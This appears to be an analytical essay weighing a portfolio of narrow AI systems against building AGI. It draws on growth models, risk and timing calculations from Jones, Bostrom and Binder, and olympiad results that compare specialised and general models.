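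### How a portfolio compares with a full AGI

Assuming a finite productivity gain makes the comparison between the two paths more informative. With an infinite gain, an AGI that covered every task would produce infinite output, making any portfolio look worthless. Suppose AI makes each task it covers *g* times as productive and, as in the upper case, freed inputs move without loss. Output then grows by a factor of (*s*·*g*^(σ−1) + 1 − *s*)^(−1/(1−σ)).

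If *g* is 10 and σ is 0.3, an AGI that covers everything makes the economy ten times as productive. A portfolio that covers 95% captures most of that benefit, making the economy 7.7 times as productive. If *g* is 100, the AGI gives a hundredfold gain, but the same portfolio gives only a 32-fold gain. To reach half the AGI's output, a portfolio needs about 84% coverage when *g* is 10 and about 97% when *g* is 100. Weak links therefore hold a portfolio back more as AI gets better at everything else. If freed inputs can't move, the 95% portfolio gives at most a 3.6-fold gain in either case.

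These figures are consistent with both of von Wendt's views about value. A 32-fold gain would make the world far better than it is today, and an aligned superintelligence would still be worth much more. The figures give less support to the stronger claim that a portfolio of narrow AIs could deliver most of a superintelligence's value, unless the portfolio's coverage were almost complete.

### Evidence from past automation

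Jones and Tonetti also tested the weak-link idea on history by estimating how US productivity would have grown if machines had kept improving after 1950 but had not taken over any new tasks. Total factor productivity growth, the part of economic growth that extra workers and machines don't explain, averaged about 1.2% a year in private business between 1950 and 2023. They estimate that freezing automation in 1950 would have removed 87% of that growth.

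The reason is again cost disease. They estimate that machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people improved at theirs. In the frozen economy, the machines' tasks would have become so cheap that they made up almost none of total cost, so further improvement in them would hardly have mattered. In the real economy, machines kept taking over more tasks, so more of the economy improved at the faster rate.

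This implies that improving a portfolio's existing systems would soon add little value. Most of the long-run benefit would come from building systems for tasks that no machine yet performs, so someone, or something like Drexler's service for making services, would have to keep adding such systems.

The 87% deserves less confidence than the mechanism, because nobody has good records of which tasks machines performed in 1957. Jones and Tonetti had ChatGPT's Deep Research tool list each sector's essential tasks and estimate what fraction of each task machines were doing in each decade. In their January draft, they called the resulting automation rates the key "weak link" in their results and put the loss from the freeze at essentially all productivity growth. The March draft has the lower figure of 87%, but its checks show that the figure depends heavily on the assumptions. The loss is 57% with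 σ = 0.1 and 134% with σ = 0.5, which would mean that productivity fell. Halving the automation rate that ChatGPT estimated cuts the gap between machines and people from 3.6 points to 0.1, which nearly eliminates the result.

### Simulations of future growth

To project the future, Jones and Tonetti use a model in which automation leads to more automation. Output funds research, which produces ideas that improve machines until they are cheaper than people at more and more tasks. Automation also speeds up research, because research uses the same inputs as the rest of the economy.

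In one simulation, AI continues the historical pattern of private business. Annual growth rises from 2% to only 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than with steady growth. In another, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people. Growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Incomes become infinite around 2060, which is impossible in a real economy but shows that growth in the model has become explosive. In a faster version, called "Moore's Law Everywhere" in slides Jones presented in May 2026, growth reaches 13% by 2040.

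Even in the computer-industry simulation, growth explodes only once the last weak links are effectively gone. Jones and Tonetti also ran variants in which people must always perform 3% of tasks. Growth then rises for a time but eventually falls to 0.5% a year, the rate at which they assume people get better at their work. A portfolio of narrow AIs that could never do those tasks would lead to the same growth rate. If AI follows the historical pattern, however, the economies with complete and incomplete automation look the same for the next 75 years. In the computer-industry simulation they diverge by mid-century, so the loss from keeping a few tasks for people depends heavily on how fast everything else improves.

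The two simulations differ so much because they have different values for a single measure of how strongly growth feeds back into further growth. Growth explodes if the measure is above 1 and eventually settles at a steady rate if it is below 1. The measure is 2.06 in the computer-industry simulation and 0.95 in the historical one, which is close enough to 1 that a small error could put it on the other side. In Jones and Tonetti's approximation, raising the automation rate from the chatbot's estimate of 1.7% a year to 1.8% would be enough to cross the threshold, though the explosion would still take a very long time to arrive.

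Other growth models leave more room for explosive growth. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) contrasts Jones and Tonetti's work with a model by Davidson and colleagues, in which innovations in different fields support one another. In that model, growth can explode even while bottlenecks remain, if automation advances fast enough.

### Objections to the weak-link model

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that the model contains nothing particular to AI. Responding to the January draft, he points out that in the model, ideas improve machines across all tasks in a fixed pattern. In practice, anyone who removed a bottleneck would make a fortune, so inventors would aim at bottlenecks. This good objection supports the case for the portfolio at least as much as the case for AGI, since narrow developers build systems for single hard-to-automate tasks.

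He also notes that the model lumps all ideas together, so it can't represent AI that improves AI. It also doesn't allow AI to change the research process itself, for example by helping scientists combine earlier work or choose better experiments. Because of these omissions, the model probably understates the value of AGI more than that of a portfolio, though a portfolio would also benefit if Drexler is right that specialised services can automate AI research.

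Coey suggests adding "digital workers" as a third kind of input, which would grow with investment in AI while the human workforce grows slowly. But machines in the model can already replace people completely at any task the machines can do. Digital workers would make a large difference only if they could do tasks that other machines can't, so this objection mostly predicts that machines will be able to do more tasks.

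Coey's remaining suggestion, to account for joint work by people and machines, is the most favourable to narrow AI. The model assigns each task either to people or to machines, but much present use of AI is joint work. If a nurse with a good diagnostic program can look after twice as many patients, the program has strengthened a weak link without automating it. The formula leaves this kind of help out of a portfolio's value. Coey admits that suggesting such extensions is far easier than building them, and he offers no growth figures.

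Peter McCluskey, who writes the blog Bayesian Investor, expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in Jones's fastest scenario. He argues that AI crossed a threshold about a decade ago, when systems began to transfer what they learned from one task to another. In his view, Jones and Tonetti's data, which end between 2017 and 2023, are too old to show the effect. He thinks general-purpose robots will match typical human workers by about 2030. After that, he argues, σ will hardly matter, because the remaining weak links will be things like energy supply rather than human labour.

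If McCluskey is right about robots, most of his conclusion follows from Jones and Tonetti's own model, which also predicts explosive growth once machines can do everything. His evidence is strongest for cognitive work, where AI has been completing longer and longer tasks. He extends that trend to physical work by assuming that software is no longer the main obstacle and that the hardware problems are ordinary engineering. His forecast also depends on general-purpose learning, so it raises the estimated value of AGI much more than that of a portfolio of systems that each learn one job.

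### Automating research or automating everything

In *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, an essay from Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argue that research won't be the source of most of AI's value. People who favour narrow AI often point to its scientific uses, such as AlphaFold. If most of AI's value did lie in research, a portfolio of narrow AIs could capture most of it without automating ordinary jobs.

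They start from official US estimates for 1988 to 2022. Research by private firms added about 0.2 percentage points to annual productivity growth. They estimate that public research added about the same amount. Output per worker grew by about 1.9% a year, so research accounts for roughly a fifth of the growth. Investment in more and better machines explains about half, and much of the rest comes from better management, learning on the job and the spread of know-how.

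Erdil and Barnett argue that AI capable of fully automating research would add more value if it were used across the whole economy. A 1% increase in labour raises US output by about 0.6%, which they reckon is around five times the effect of a 1% increase in research. The economy also spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on research labour. They accept that fully automated research would still be very valuable and could add at least a few percentage points to annual growth.

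They also doubt that AI could automate research first. They took 14 tasks that medical scientists perform from a US government survey of occupations, and judged that abstract reasoning alone would be enough for six. Only one of those six was among the five most important tasks. The other four included handling toxic materials and preparing tissue samples. They argue that by the time AI could do all of this, it could do most other jobs too.

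Their argument also applies to AI research. Better algorithms may need large experiments as well as clever researchers, and those experiments need computer chips, which have to be manufactured. Estimates for US manufacturing put the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital at about 0.7. Epoch AI calculates that a similar value in AI research would stop a software-only explosion before efficiency had improved tenfold. Nobody has a good estimate of the value for AI research, and if it is 1 or higher, the explosion could continue. The possibility of a low value weakens one of von Wendt's reasons for rating AGI so highly, since self-improvement would then depend on factories and power stations as well as intelligence.

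There are several replies. AI research may be among the first work to be automated, even if laboratory science isn't, because AI researchers are expensive, trial and error is easy in their field, and few regulations stand in the way. Past research tools may also be a poor guide to newer ones. Erdil and Barnett see the modest effects of earlier coding tools as evidence of bottlenecks, but they wrote when GPT-4.5 was current, and the tools and how people use them have changed a great deal since. Research also has benefits that its funders don't capture, so low spending on it doesn't prove that it is worth little. Erdil and Barnett anticipate this last reply, arguing that even if research explained all productivity growth, a 1% increase in research would raise output by only about 0.3%, half the effect of the same increase in labour.

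These replies all take output as the measure of value, but health gives a strong reason to question that. A cure for cancer might add little to national income but be worth an enormous amount to the people it saved. Conversable Economist suggests that AI-based research could give the average living person several more decades of healthy life, and that such gains might matter more than economic growth.

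US economists often value a statistical life at about $10 million, the figure Jones uses when he considers how much to spend on preventing AI catastrophes. At that rate, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to the person who faces it, which is more than average annual output per person. A few very good medical systems could therefore be worth far more than their coverage suggests. But medicine has weak links too, including clinical trials, manufacturing and bedside care, so a system that only proposes drugs can't get them to patients by itself.

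Erdil and Barnett's figures are therefore evidence against building only a small portfolio of scientific tools if the goal is wealth, but much weaker evidence if the goal is health. Even for wealth, the figures support automating many kinds of work, which a large portfolio of narrow AIs could also do if developers were willing to build systems for thousands of ordinary jobs.

### Physical work limits both paths

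The comparison so far has assumed that the AGI can do every task, but without capable robots it could design a house but not build one. Jones's essay likewise assigns cognitive tasks to AI and physical tasks to AI combined with advanced robots.

*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) treats the limit formally. Moravec's paradox is the observation that tasks people find hard, such as chess, are often easier to automate than tasks people find easy, such as walking. The paper assumes that at least some physical tasks are essential bottlenecks. If computing power is finite, people may keep those tasks because automating them would take too much of it. If computing power grows without limit, people keep them only if at least one essential task can't be automated with any amount of computation. That is a much stronger assumption, and progress in robotics could prove it wrong.

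Without robots, the gap between the two paths narrows considerably. Suppose an AGI does all cognitive work, which is a third of the economy by cost, and a portfolio does three-quarters of that work, or 25% of the economy. With infinite productivity, σ = 0.3 and no movement of freed inputs, the AGI raises output by 19% and the portfolio by 13%. If freed inputs do move, the gains are 78% and 51%. In both cases, the portfolio captures about two-thirds of the AGI's benefit, because the same unautomated physical work limits both.

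Narrow systems can do physical work too, as driverless cars show. A portfolio that included good specialised robots could have higher coverage than an AGI confined to computers. The AGI might catch up by designing its own robots, but people would have to build the first ones, and testing and manufacturing would take time. Some limits would remain even with excellent robots. Conversable Economist mentions land, natural resources and the pace of organisational and political change.

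The AGI's advantage in output is therefore greatest if capable robots arrive with it and let it take over nearly all the tasks that a portfolio would leave to people. Without such robots, a portfolio that automates somewhat fewer tasks than the AGI could provide a large share of the economic benefit, although these models can't measure the value of discoveries that only a superintelligence would make.

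## Weighing a larger prize against risk and delay

An aligned AGI could be worth more than any portfolio of narrow AIs, but trying to build one could still be the wrong choice because the attempt might produce a misaligned AGI. The probability of success needed to justify the attempt depends on three amounts, all measured relative to today's world: the value of an aligned AGI (*A*), the value of relying permanently on narrow AI (*N*), and the loss from a misaligned AGI (*L*).

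### The break-even probability

If the chance of alignment is *p*, building AGI has an expected value of *pA* − (1 − *p*)*L*, and keeping to narrow AI has a value of *N*. The two are equal when

*p* = (*N* + *L*)/(*A* + *L*).

Above this break-even probability, building AGI is the better bet.

Three invented cases, all with *L* = 100, show how much the break-even probability can vary. If *A* is 100 and *N* is 40, it is 140/200, or 70%. If the portfolio is nearly as good as the AGI, with *N* at 90, it rises to 95%. Compared with the portfolio, success would then gain only 10 and failure would lose 190, so success has to be 19 times as likely as failure. If *A* is 10,000 and *N* is 40, the break-even probability drops to about 1.4%, and building an AGI would make sense even if it were almost certain to be misaligned.

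The third result is misleading because *N* stands for never building AGI. People who keep to narrow AI can still decide to build AGI later, while losing control to a misaligned AGI is probably irreversible. Suppose decades of alignment research would give people on the narrow path an even chance of building an aligned AGI. That path is then worth 40 + 0.5 × 10,000 − 0.5 × 100 = 4,990, and the break-even probability for building AGI now rises from 1.4% to about 50%. The size of the prize is therefore a strong reason to make sure of winning it eventually, but only a weak reason to hurry, unless the delay itself would lose a great deal of value.

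### How large the prize can be

Wealth alone also seems unlikely to make *A* a hundred times as large as *L*. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) considers an AI that raises consumption growth from 2% to 10% a year but carries a one-time risk of killing everyone, and calculates the highest risk worth taking. It starts from an estimate that a year of life is worth about $250,000, or roughly six years' consumption, to an American who consumes about $40,000 a year.

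How much risk a larger prize justifies depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure with γ (gamma). When γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, without limit. When γ is 2, wellbeing approaches a ceiling. In Jones's model, with γ at 2 and today's consumption set to 1, a year with consumption *c* is worth 7 − 1/*c*. A year is worth 6 today and can never be worth more than 7, so even infinite wealth would raise its value by only a sixth, while extinction would eliminate all of it.

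Jones's highest acceptable risks of extinction are:

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, death rate halved | Infinite consumption at once | Infinite consumption, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

With γ at 2 or 3, people should accept only a small risk even for unlimited wealth. But if AI also cut the yearly risk of dying from 1% to 0.5%, doubling life expectancy to 200 years, a risk of more than a quarter would be acceptable. In this model, extra years don't lose value the way extra goods do, and people care about their total risk of dying, whether from cancer or AI.

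Jones doesn't consider a portfolio, but one does very well under his assumptions. In one of the economic examples above, an AGI made the economy 100 times as productive and a portfolio with 95% coverage made it 32 times as productive. If consumption rises in step and γ is 2, the gains in wellbeing are 0.99 and 0.97, so the portfolio captures about 98% of the AGI's benefit. Since extinction would reduce wellbeing by 6, the break-even probability is 99.7%. Even with γ at 1, it is 89%. These figures ignore the time either path would take, but they show that a large gap in output can mean a very small gap in wellbeing. The case for accepting much risk therefore depends on whether an AGI could extend or improve lives in ways a portfolio couldn't.

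Giving more weight to the future doesn't always lower the acceptable risk of extinction in Jones's model. With γ at 2 and infinite consumption, lowering the discount rate reduces that risk from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI has no effect on mortality. If AI halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises from 30% to 91%, because every later generation would live longer too. That result assumes the choice is now or never. If narrow medical AI or a later AGI could halve the death rate some decades from now, only a few generations would miss the benefit, which is far too small a loss to justify a 91% risk of extinction.

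Jones acknowledges that it may be best to delay until safety work has lowered the risk. Houlden (2024) extended the model in *The AI Dilemma* to include that possibility and, after correcting a coding error in 2025, found settings in which some pause was best.

### Narrow AI first, AGI later

The option missing from the break-even formula is to use narrow AI now and build AGI later. Suppose a year's wait raises the chance of alignment by Δ*p*. Narrow AI provides benefits *n* during that year, and postponing AGI costs *D*. Waiting pays if

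Δ*p* × (*A* + *L*) + *n* > *D*.

The first term is the value of turning some possible failures into successes. If *A* and *L* are both 100 and a year's delay loses 2% of *A*, a year without narrow AI has to raise the chance of alignment by one percentage point to break even. If narrow AI provides a benefit of 1 in the meantime, half a percentage point is enough.

When *A* is 10,000, the same 2% is 200, so a benefit of 1 barely affects the decision. Narrow AI can still matter a great deal by lowering *D*. Much of the harm from delay is that people die before AGI arrives, and a good cancer drug keeps some of them alive until then. Narrow AI can also raise *D*, such as by making biological weapons easier to design.

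The size of *D* depends on whose losses count. A person who dies next year may lose everything AGI could have offered them, but humanity as a whole may lose very little if AGI arrives a year late.

### Delay when all future people count

*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) begins with an apparent argument for haste. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, has about ten trillion stars. If each could support ten billion people, every second's delay in settling the supercluster loses more than ten trillion potential lives. A utilitarian who wants to maximize wellbeing might conclude that nothing matters more than faster technology.

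Bostrom draws the opposite conclusion, because galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay people could realistically cause would last years or decades. He defines an existential risk as one that could wipe out intelligent life from Earth or permanently and drastically limit its potential. He calculates that reducing such risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. If the future lasts a billion years, 1% of it is ten million years. A one-year delay then loses a billionth of *A*, so almost any safety gain would justify it.

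This doesn't justify waiting forever, because a nuclear war or an engineered plague could happen first. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, weighs such background risks against the risk from AGI. In Bostrom's summary of the model, the best time to launch is when the proportional rate of safety improvement has fallen to the yearly rate of background risk. Suppose other catastrophes pose a 0.1% risk to humanity each year and safety work removes a tenth of the remaining AI risk each year. Under this rule, the best time to launch is when the AI risk reaches about 0.9%, which takes 29 years if it starts at 20%. Binder was surprised at how easily it could be rational to accept a risk of a few per cent.

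The view that counts all future people favours narrow AI only as a temporary stage. Unless narrow systems could also settle space, relying on them permanently could keep humanity from most of its possible future, which would be an existential catastrophe by Bostrom's definition.

Some readers are uneasy about basing policy on astronomical numbers, which could justify almost any sacrifice by people living today. In a later paper, Bostrom estimated that reducing existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred times the value of a million lives. The mathematician Olle Häggström wrote in a 2016 book that he was "extremely uneasy" about politicians taking this claim literally, as he recalls in *Full speed ahead!*

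### Delay when only people now alive count

The 2003 paper also considered a person-affecting view, which counts only how things go for people who exist or will exist anyway. On this view, it is not a loss if extinction prevents future people from being born. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) applies this view to people now alive. It compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, since everyone alive today will die without some great advance in medicine.

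In his simplest model, the average person lives another 40 years without superintelligence. A successful launch would keep everyone's risk of dying at that of a healthy 20-year-old, for a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. A failed launch kills everyone immediately. Launching raises life expectancy if the risk of failure, *x*, satisfies (1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, or *x* below about 97%. If success added only 20 years to the original 40, the limit would be 33%.

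The break-even formula gives the same answer, with *A* = 1,360 extra years, *L* = 40 and *N* = 0. That answer depends heavily on *N* being zero. If narrow medicine alone could give people 700 years, *N* would be 660 and the break-even chance of success would rise from 3% to 50%.

Bostrom doesn't recommend accepting a 97% risk, and his later models let people wait for safety work. If *x*₀ is the risk at the start, *r* the continuous rate at which it falls, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, the best time to wait is

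*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*x*₀(*m*₀ + *r*)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁)],

or zero if the formula gives a negative number. With *m*₀ at 1/40 and *m*₁ at 1/1,400, it produces these waits:

| AI risk at the start | Risk falls by 1% a year | By 10% a year | By 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | None | 6.8 months |
| 20% | None | 8.1 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | None | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| 80% | 14.3 years | 13.8 years | 4.6 years |

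The percentages at the top are shares of the remaining risk, so a 10% fall takes a risk of 20% down to 18%. Long waits make sense mainly when the initial risk is high and safety work is fairly slow. If the work is very slow, many people die during the wait while the risk hardly changes, and if it is very fast, it is soon finished and no long wait is needed.

Other assumptions change the waits, most of all when safety work is slow. Discounting later years at 3% extends the 8-month wait to 2.6 years. If the risk starts at 80% and falls by only 1% a year, the same discounting extends the wait from 14 years to 76. If life after AGI is also twice as good and each extra year is worth less than the one before, the 8-month wait becomes 1.1 years. Under these combined assumptions, if the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, the best wait is 8.4 years, and launching then still carries a 21%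 risk of killing everyone.

Bostrom expects a pause to do most good just after AGI becomes possible, because safety work should go fastest when researchers can study the real system and use it to help them. In one scenario the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for about four months, then 25% a year for a year, and then much more slowly. The best policy in such models is often to reach AGI quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before full deployment, rather than wait to build AGI until someone has solved alignment. This result depends heavily on the assumed burst of safety progress and on developers actually stopping.

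### What narrow medicine would change

Narrow AI could change these results by keeping people alive. If it had already halved the death rate in Bostrom's basic model, the wait given by the formula for a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year would increase from 8 months to 6.6 years. Bostrom gives a more hopeful example, in which people become confident that age-related decline will slow by 90% within five years. They might then sensibly put off AGI for 50 years, because about as many people would die during that wait as now die in less than ten years.

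He doubts that such gains would come quickly, given how long clinical trials and worldwide distribution take. He also thinks that if mortality changes dramatically around the arrival of AGI, it is more likely to rise than fall, partly because near-AGI systems could raise tensions between countries enough to start a major war. If the death rate doubled in the same example, launching at once would be the best choice under the formula.

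Several readers thought Bostrom gave the alternatives too little attention. One, in the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, asked why he modelled safety progress in detail but assigned no probability to advances in biotechnology. Another called the choice between superintelligence and stagnation a false dichotomy, for much the same reason as von Wendt. Bostrom agreed that better longevity medicine would justify waiting longer, but noted that technical progress had been slow. The readers were right to question his assumption about medicine. His models include a fall in mortality before AGI only as a variation, so their main results apply to a world where narrow medicine achieves little.

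The basic model also overstates the harm of waiting. It assumes a constant death rate of 1/40, or 2.5% of people each year. Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to less than 0.8% a year in a world of about eight billion, because most people alive now will die decades from now. Using 0.8% in the formula extends the 8-month wait to about 11 years, or somewhat less after accounting for people ageing while they wait. This correction doesn't depend on new medicine or concern for future generations.

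### Whose losses count

Most people probably hold neither of Bostrom's two views. Jan Kulveit, a commenter on the 2026 paper, objected that ordinary people want things it leaves out, such as happy lives for their children, a world that doesn't end and a world they can understand. Bostrom replied that he was examining one part of ethics at a time. He added that concern for children favours waiting, while concern for elderly parents favours speed. Another commenter cited a survey by Schubert and colleagues in which people, when asked in the plainest way, did not find human extinction uniquely bad.

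Even a small concern for later generations makes the wait much longer in Bostrom's basic model. One commenter reran it for people willing to give up a tenth of their life expectancy for everyone who might come after them. In the 20% example, the wait increased from 8 months to 11 years, and those who waited could still expect more than 1,000 years of life.

The models also treat a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of people. Jones notes that many people reject this. In response to Bostrom's 97% figure, a commenter asked who would kill 97% of humanity so that the rest could live for 1,400 years. Bostrom answered that the model shows only which risks raise life expectancy, not which are acceptable. For anyone who cares about future generations, even killing 97% of humanity is less bad than a 97% chance of extinction, because some people are certain to survive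 and can have descendants.

Häggström objects that Bostrom never mentions consent. He thinks developers should get the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population before building superintelligence. No value of *A* or *L* can settle this, since even a bet with good odds may need the permission of the people whose lives are at stake.

The table below compares the different views while keeping the facts about AI the same. In every row, the risk from AI starts at 20%, and safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. The first three rows use Bostrom's formula for people now alive, and the last two use Binder's rule for all future people.

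| What a year's delay costs | AI risk at launch | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% of people now alive die (Bostrom's assumption) | 19% | 8 months |
| 1.25% die, because narrow medicine has halved that rate | 10% | 6.6 years |
| 0.8% die (about today's rate) | 6% | 11 years |
| 0.1% chance that another catastrophe ends humanity's future | 0.9% | 29 years |
| 0.01% chance of such a catastrophe | 0.09% | 51 years |

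The initial AI risk affects how long people should wait, but not the level of risk at which they should stop waiting. That level depends on how fast safety work progresses and how much is lost in a year's delay. Two people could agree on every fact about AI and still differ by a factor of twenty on how much risk is worth taking, because one counts the people who will die this year and the other counts everyone who might ever live. Without any background risk, they would differ far more, since Bostrom's 2.5% is 25 million times the billionth of *A* that all future people lose from a year's delay.

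This difference might not matter if safety work made no progress, because waiting would then gain nothing on either view except whatever narrow AI provided in the meantime.

The two views also differ on which narrow AI systems are most valuable. For people now alive, they are systems that prevent deaths from disease and ageing, while for all future people, they are systems that make pandemics and wars less likely. On the second view, a medical system could do more harm than good if it also made plagues easier to design.

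## Tests that set general and specialised systems the same task

A portfolio of narrow AIs is worth more if each system does its own job better than a general system would. Theory can't establish whether it does, but contests in which specialised and general systems attempt the same problems under the same limits can provide evidence. Programming and mathematics have the best records of such contests because both have yearly olympiads with new problems and strict scoring.

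Few of these comparisons cleanly separate general systems from specialised ones. Most of the specialised entrants are general-purpose models with further training on one kind of problem, or with an added procedure for generating, testing and choosing answers. Some of the general entrants have also had special preparation.

### Hand-built strategy in programming

The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) gives young programmers six problems over two days, with five hours each day. Each problem is worth 100 points, divided among subtasks, and contestants may submit up to 50 programs per problem. OpenAI entered a specialised system, o1-ioi, in 2024 and later compared it with a more general successor in *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025).

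OpenAI started with o1, a general-purpose model that reasons at length before it answers, and trained it further on hard programming problems. OpenAI's engineers then designed a procedure for choosing which programs to submit. The model wrote 10,000 programs for each subtask, along with random inputs to test them on. The procedure grouped programs that gave the same outputs, ranked the groups, and submitted programs from the best ones.

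The system scored 213 points out of 600, close to the middle of the human field. Fifty random choices from the same programs would have scored 156, so the selection procedure helped. But when OpenAI raised the limit to 10,000 submissions per problem, the score rose to 362, just above the gold-medal threshold, which means the system had written programs good enough for gold but failed to select them under the original limit.

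OpenAI's next reasoning model, o3, scored 396 on the same problems with only 50 submissions each. It wrote about 1,000 programs per problem, and OpenAI submitted the 50 that had taken the most computation to produce. During training, o3 had learned to write a slow, simple program and check its faster one against it, without anyone designing a testing strategy for it.

Generality may not fully explain this result, because o3 was also a newer model and OpenAI had used much more computing power to train it. Ratings on Codeforces, a website that hosts programming contests, help to separate the effect of specialisation from that of moving to a newer model. The original o1 had a rating of 1673. Further training on programming raised that to 1807, and the full selection procedure raised it to 2214. The rating for o3 was 2724. Specialising o1 therefore added 541 points and gave the better system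 until o3 was ready, with a rating another 510 points higher.

The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI system wins a gold medal level score* reports that OpenAI entered a group of general-purpose models in the 2025 contest rather than training a special one, and that the group finished ahead of all but five of the 330 human contestants. The best of the models had recently reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and OpenAI used it unchanged. An advanced version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reached gold-medal level in that year's world finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), two months after doing so in mathematics, as Lin and Cheng reported in *Gemini achieves gold-medal level at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals* (2025). If training on mathematics harms programming, the harm was too small to keep either company from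 a gold-level score.

Hand-built procedures remained useful for weaker models. In *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025) combined gpt-oss-120b, a general model that anyone can download, with a procedure much like OpenAI's old one. The combination reached gold-medal level on the 2025 IOI problems.

### Small specialists and larger general models

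A later Nvidia project comes closer to a controlled test. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues, 2026) compares two general-purpose models with specialised versions of each. Nemotron-3-Nano has 30 billion parameters and uses about 3 billion of them at a time, while Nemotron-3-Ultra has 550 billion and uses 55 billion.

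The team collected 22,000 contest problems and used another general model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, to generate written reasoning for them. They trained the small model on 1.2 million of the resulting examples and the large one on about 478,000. They then trained the small model further on 2,847 problems from the same collection, marking its answers automatically. The table gives single-attempt scores, and "CC" marks the specialised versions. LiveCodeBench Pro is a collection of olympiad-level programming problems.

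| Model | Type | IOI 2025 | ICPC 2025 | LiveCodeBench Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nano | Small, general | 21.7% | 16.9% | 17.6% |
| Nano-CC | Small, specialised | 48.5% | 51.0% | 71.6% |
| Ultra | Large, general | 45.5% | 54.0% | 72.6% |
| Ultra-CC | Large, specialised | 50.7% | 57.4% | 74.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | General, source of the training examples | 55.3% | 65.8% | 69.5% |
| GLM-5.2 | General | 66.0% | 65.7% | 83.8% |

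Specialised training brought a small model, Nano-CC, roughly level with Ultra, a general model that uses 18 times as many parameters at a time. Nano-CC beat Ultra on the IOI problems and scored slightly lower on the other two tests. This is encouraging for the portfolio of narrow AIs, because a small model is much cheaper to run.

But GLM-5.2, a general model from another company, beat both specialised models on all three tests. Much of the specialised models' skill also came from a general model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, whose worked answers they were trained on. Nano-CC scored below this teacher on two of the three tests, as models trained this way often do. When the team used GLM-5.2 as the teacher instead, Ultra-CC's score on the IOI problems rose 8.7 points, from 50.7% to 59.4%. That was more than the 5.2 points Ultra had gained from the original specialised training. A portfolio of specialised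 models that learns from general models will therefore improve as the general models do.

The small model also gained more from specialising, improving by 27 percentage points on the IOI problems while the large one improved by 5. Part of the difference comes from the small model's longer training. Ficek and colleagues also point to Ultra's much stronger start, which left it less room to improve.

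Both specialised models did much better with a procedure called GenCorrect. In each of five rounds, the system writes up to 200 programs for a problem and submits ten that differ from one another. It then uses the scores to guide the next round. On the 2025 IOI problems, GenCorrect raised Nano-CC's score from 291 points to 468 and Ultra-CC's from 304 to 502. A gold medal required 438.

For the 2026 contest, the team used the version of Ultra-CC that had learned from GLM-5.2 and let it write 1,000 programs per problem in the last round. They ran it during the contest, with the same limits on time, internet access and submissions as the contestants, though without official supervision. It scored 535 out of 600, and the best human scored 498. Ficek and colleagues believe that no AI system had previously outscored the top contestant on any IOI problem set. The system used up to 760 Nvidia GB300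 chips, so it did not compete with the contestants on equal resources.

Two years after o1-ioi finished near the middle of the field, a specialised system outscored everyone in the contest. The score doesn't show how much the specialised training contributed, because the published 2026 results don't include a general model that used the same procedure without that training. GLM-5.2 scored higher than Ultra-CC on single attempts and might have done even better with that procedure. The team's contest-specific changes to the procedure probably mattered little, since five later runs with the ordinary version averaged 522 and ranged from 495 to 546.

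### The Mathematical Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) sets six problems, each worth seven points, in two sessions of four and a half hours. *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) describes two specialised systems that Google DeepMind used to attempt the 2024 problems. AlphaGeometry 2 solved geometry problems. AlphaProof worked on the rest by writing proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Together they scored 28 out of 42, one point below the gold-medal threshold.

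AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 worked as a very small portfolio. AlphaGeometry 2 solved its problem within 19 seconds of receiving it in formal language, and AlphaProof solved the hardest problem of the year, which only five contestants solved. But people had to translate the problems into formal language first, and some solutions took up to three days. Neither system solved the two problems in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement, so together they missed a third of the marks.

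AlphaProof also took a lot of computing power, although its network has only 3 billion parameters. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, put its main training at about 80,000 chip-days, equivalent to 4,000 of Google's AI chips running for 20 days. For the hardest problems, the system generated many variants and trained on those before trying again, which could take hundreds of chip-days per problem. It also needed a general model, a version of Gemini, to turn about a million ordinary mathematics problems into 80 million formal ones for it to practise on.

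In 2025, Google used Gemini itself, which scored 35 within the contestants' time limit, according to Luong and Lockhart (2025) in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*. The model read the problems and wrote its proofs in ordinary language, so nobody had to translate either. An OpenAI model also scored 35. Its developers had chosen general training methods over formal proof tools, according to Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI's IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*.

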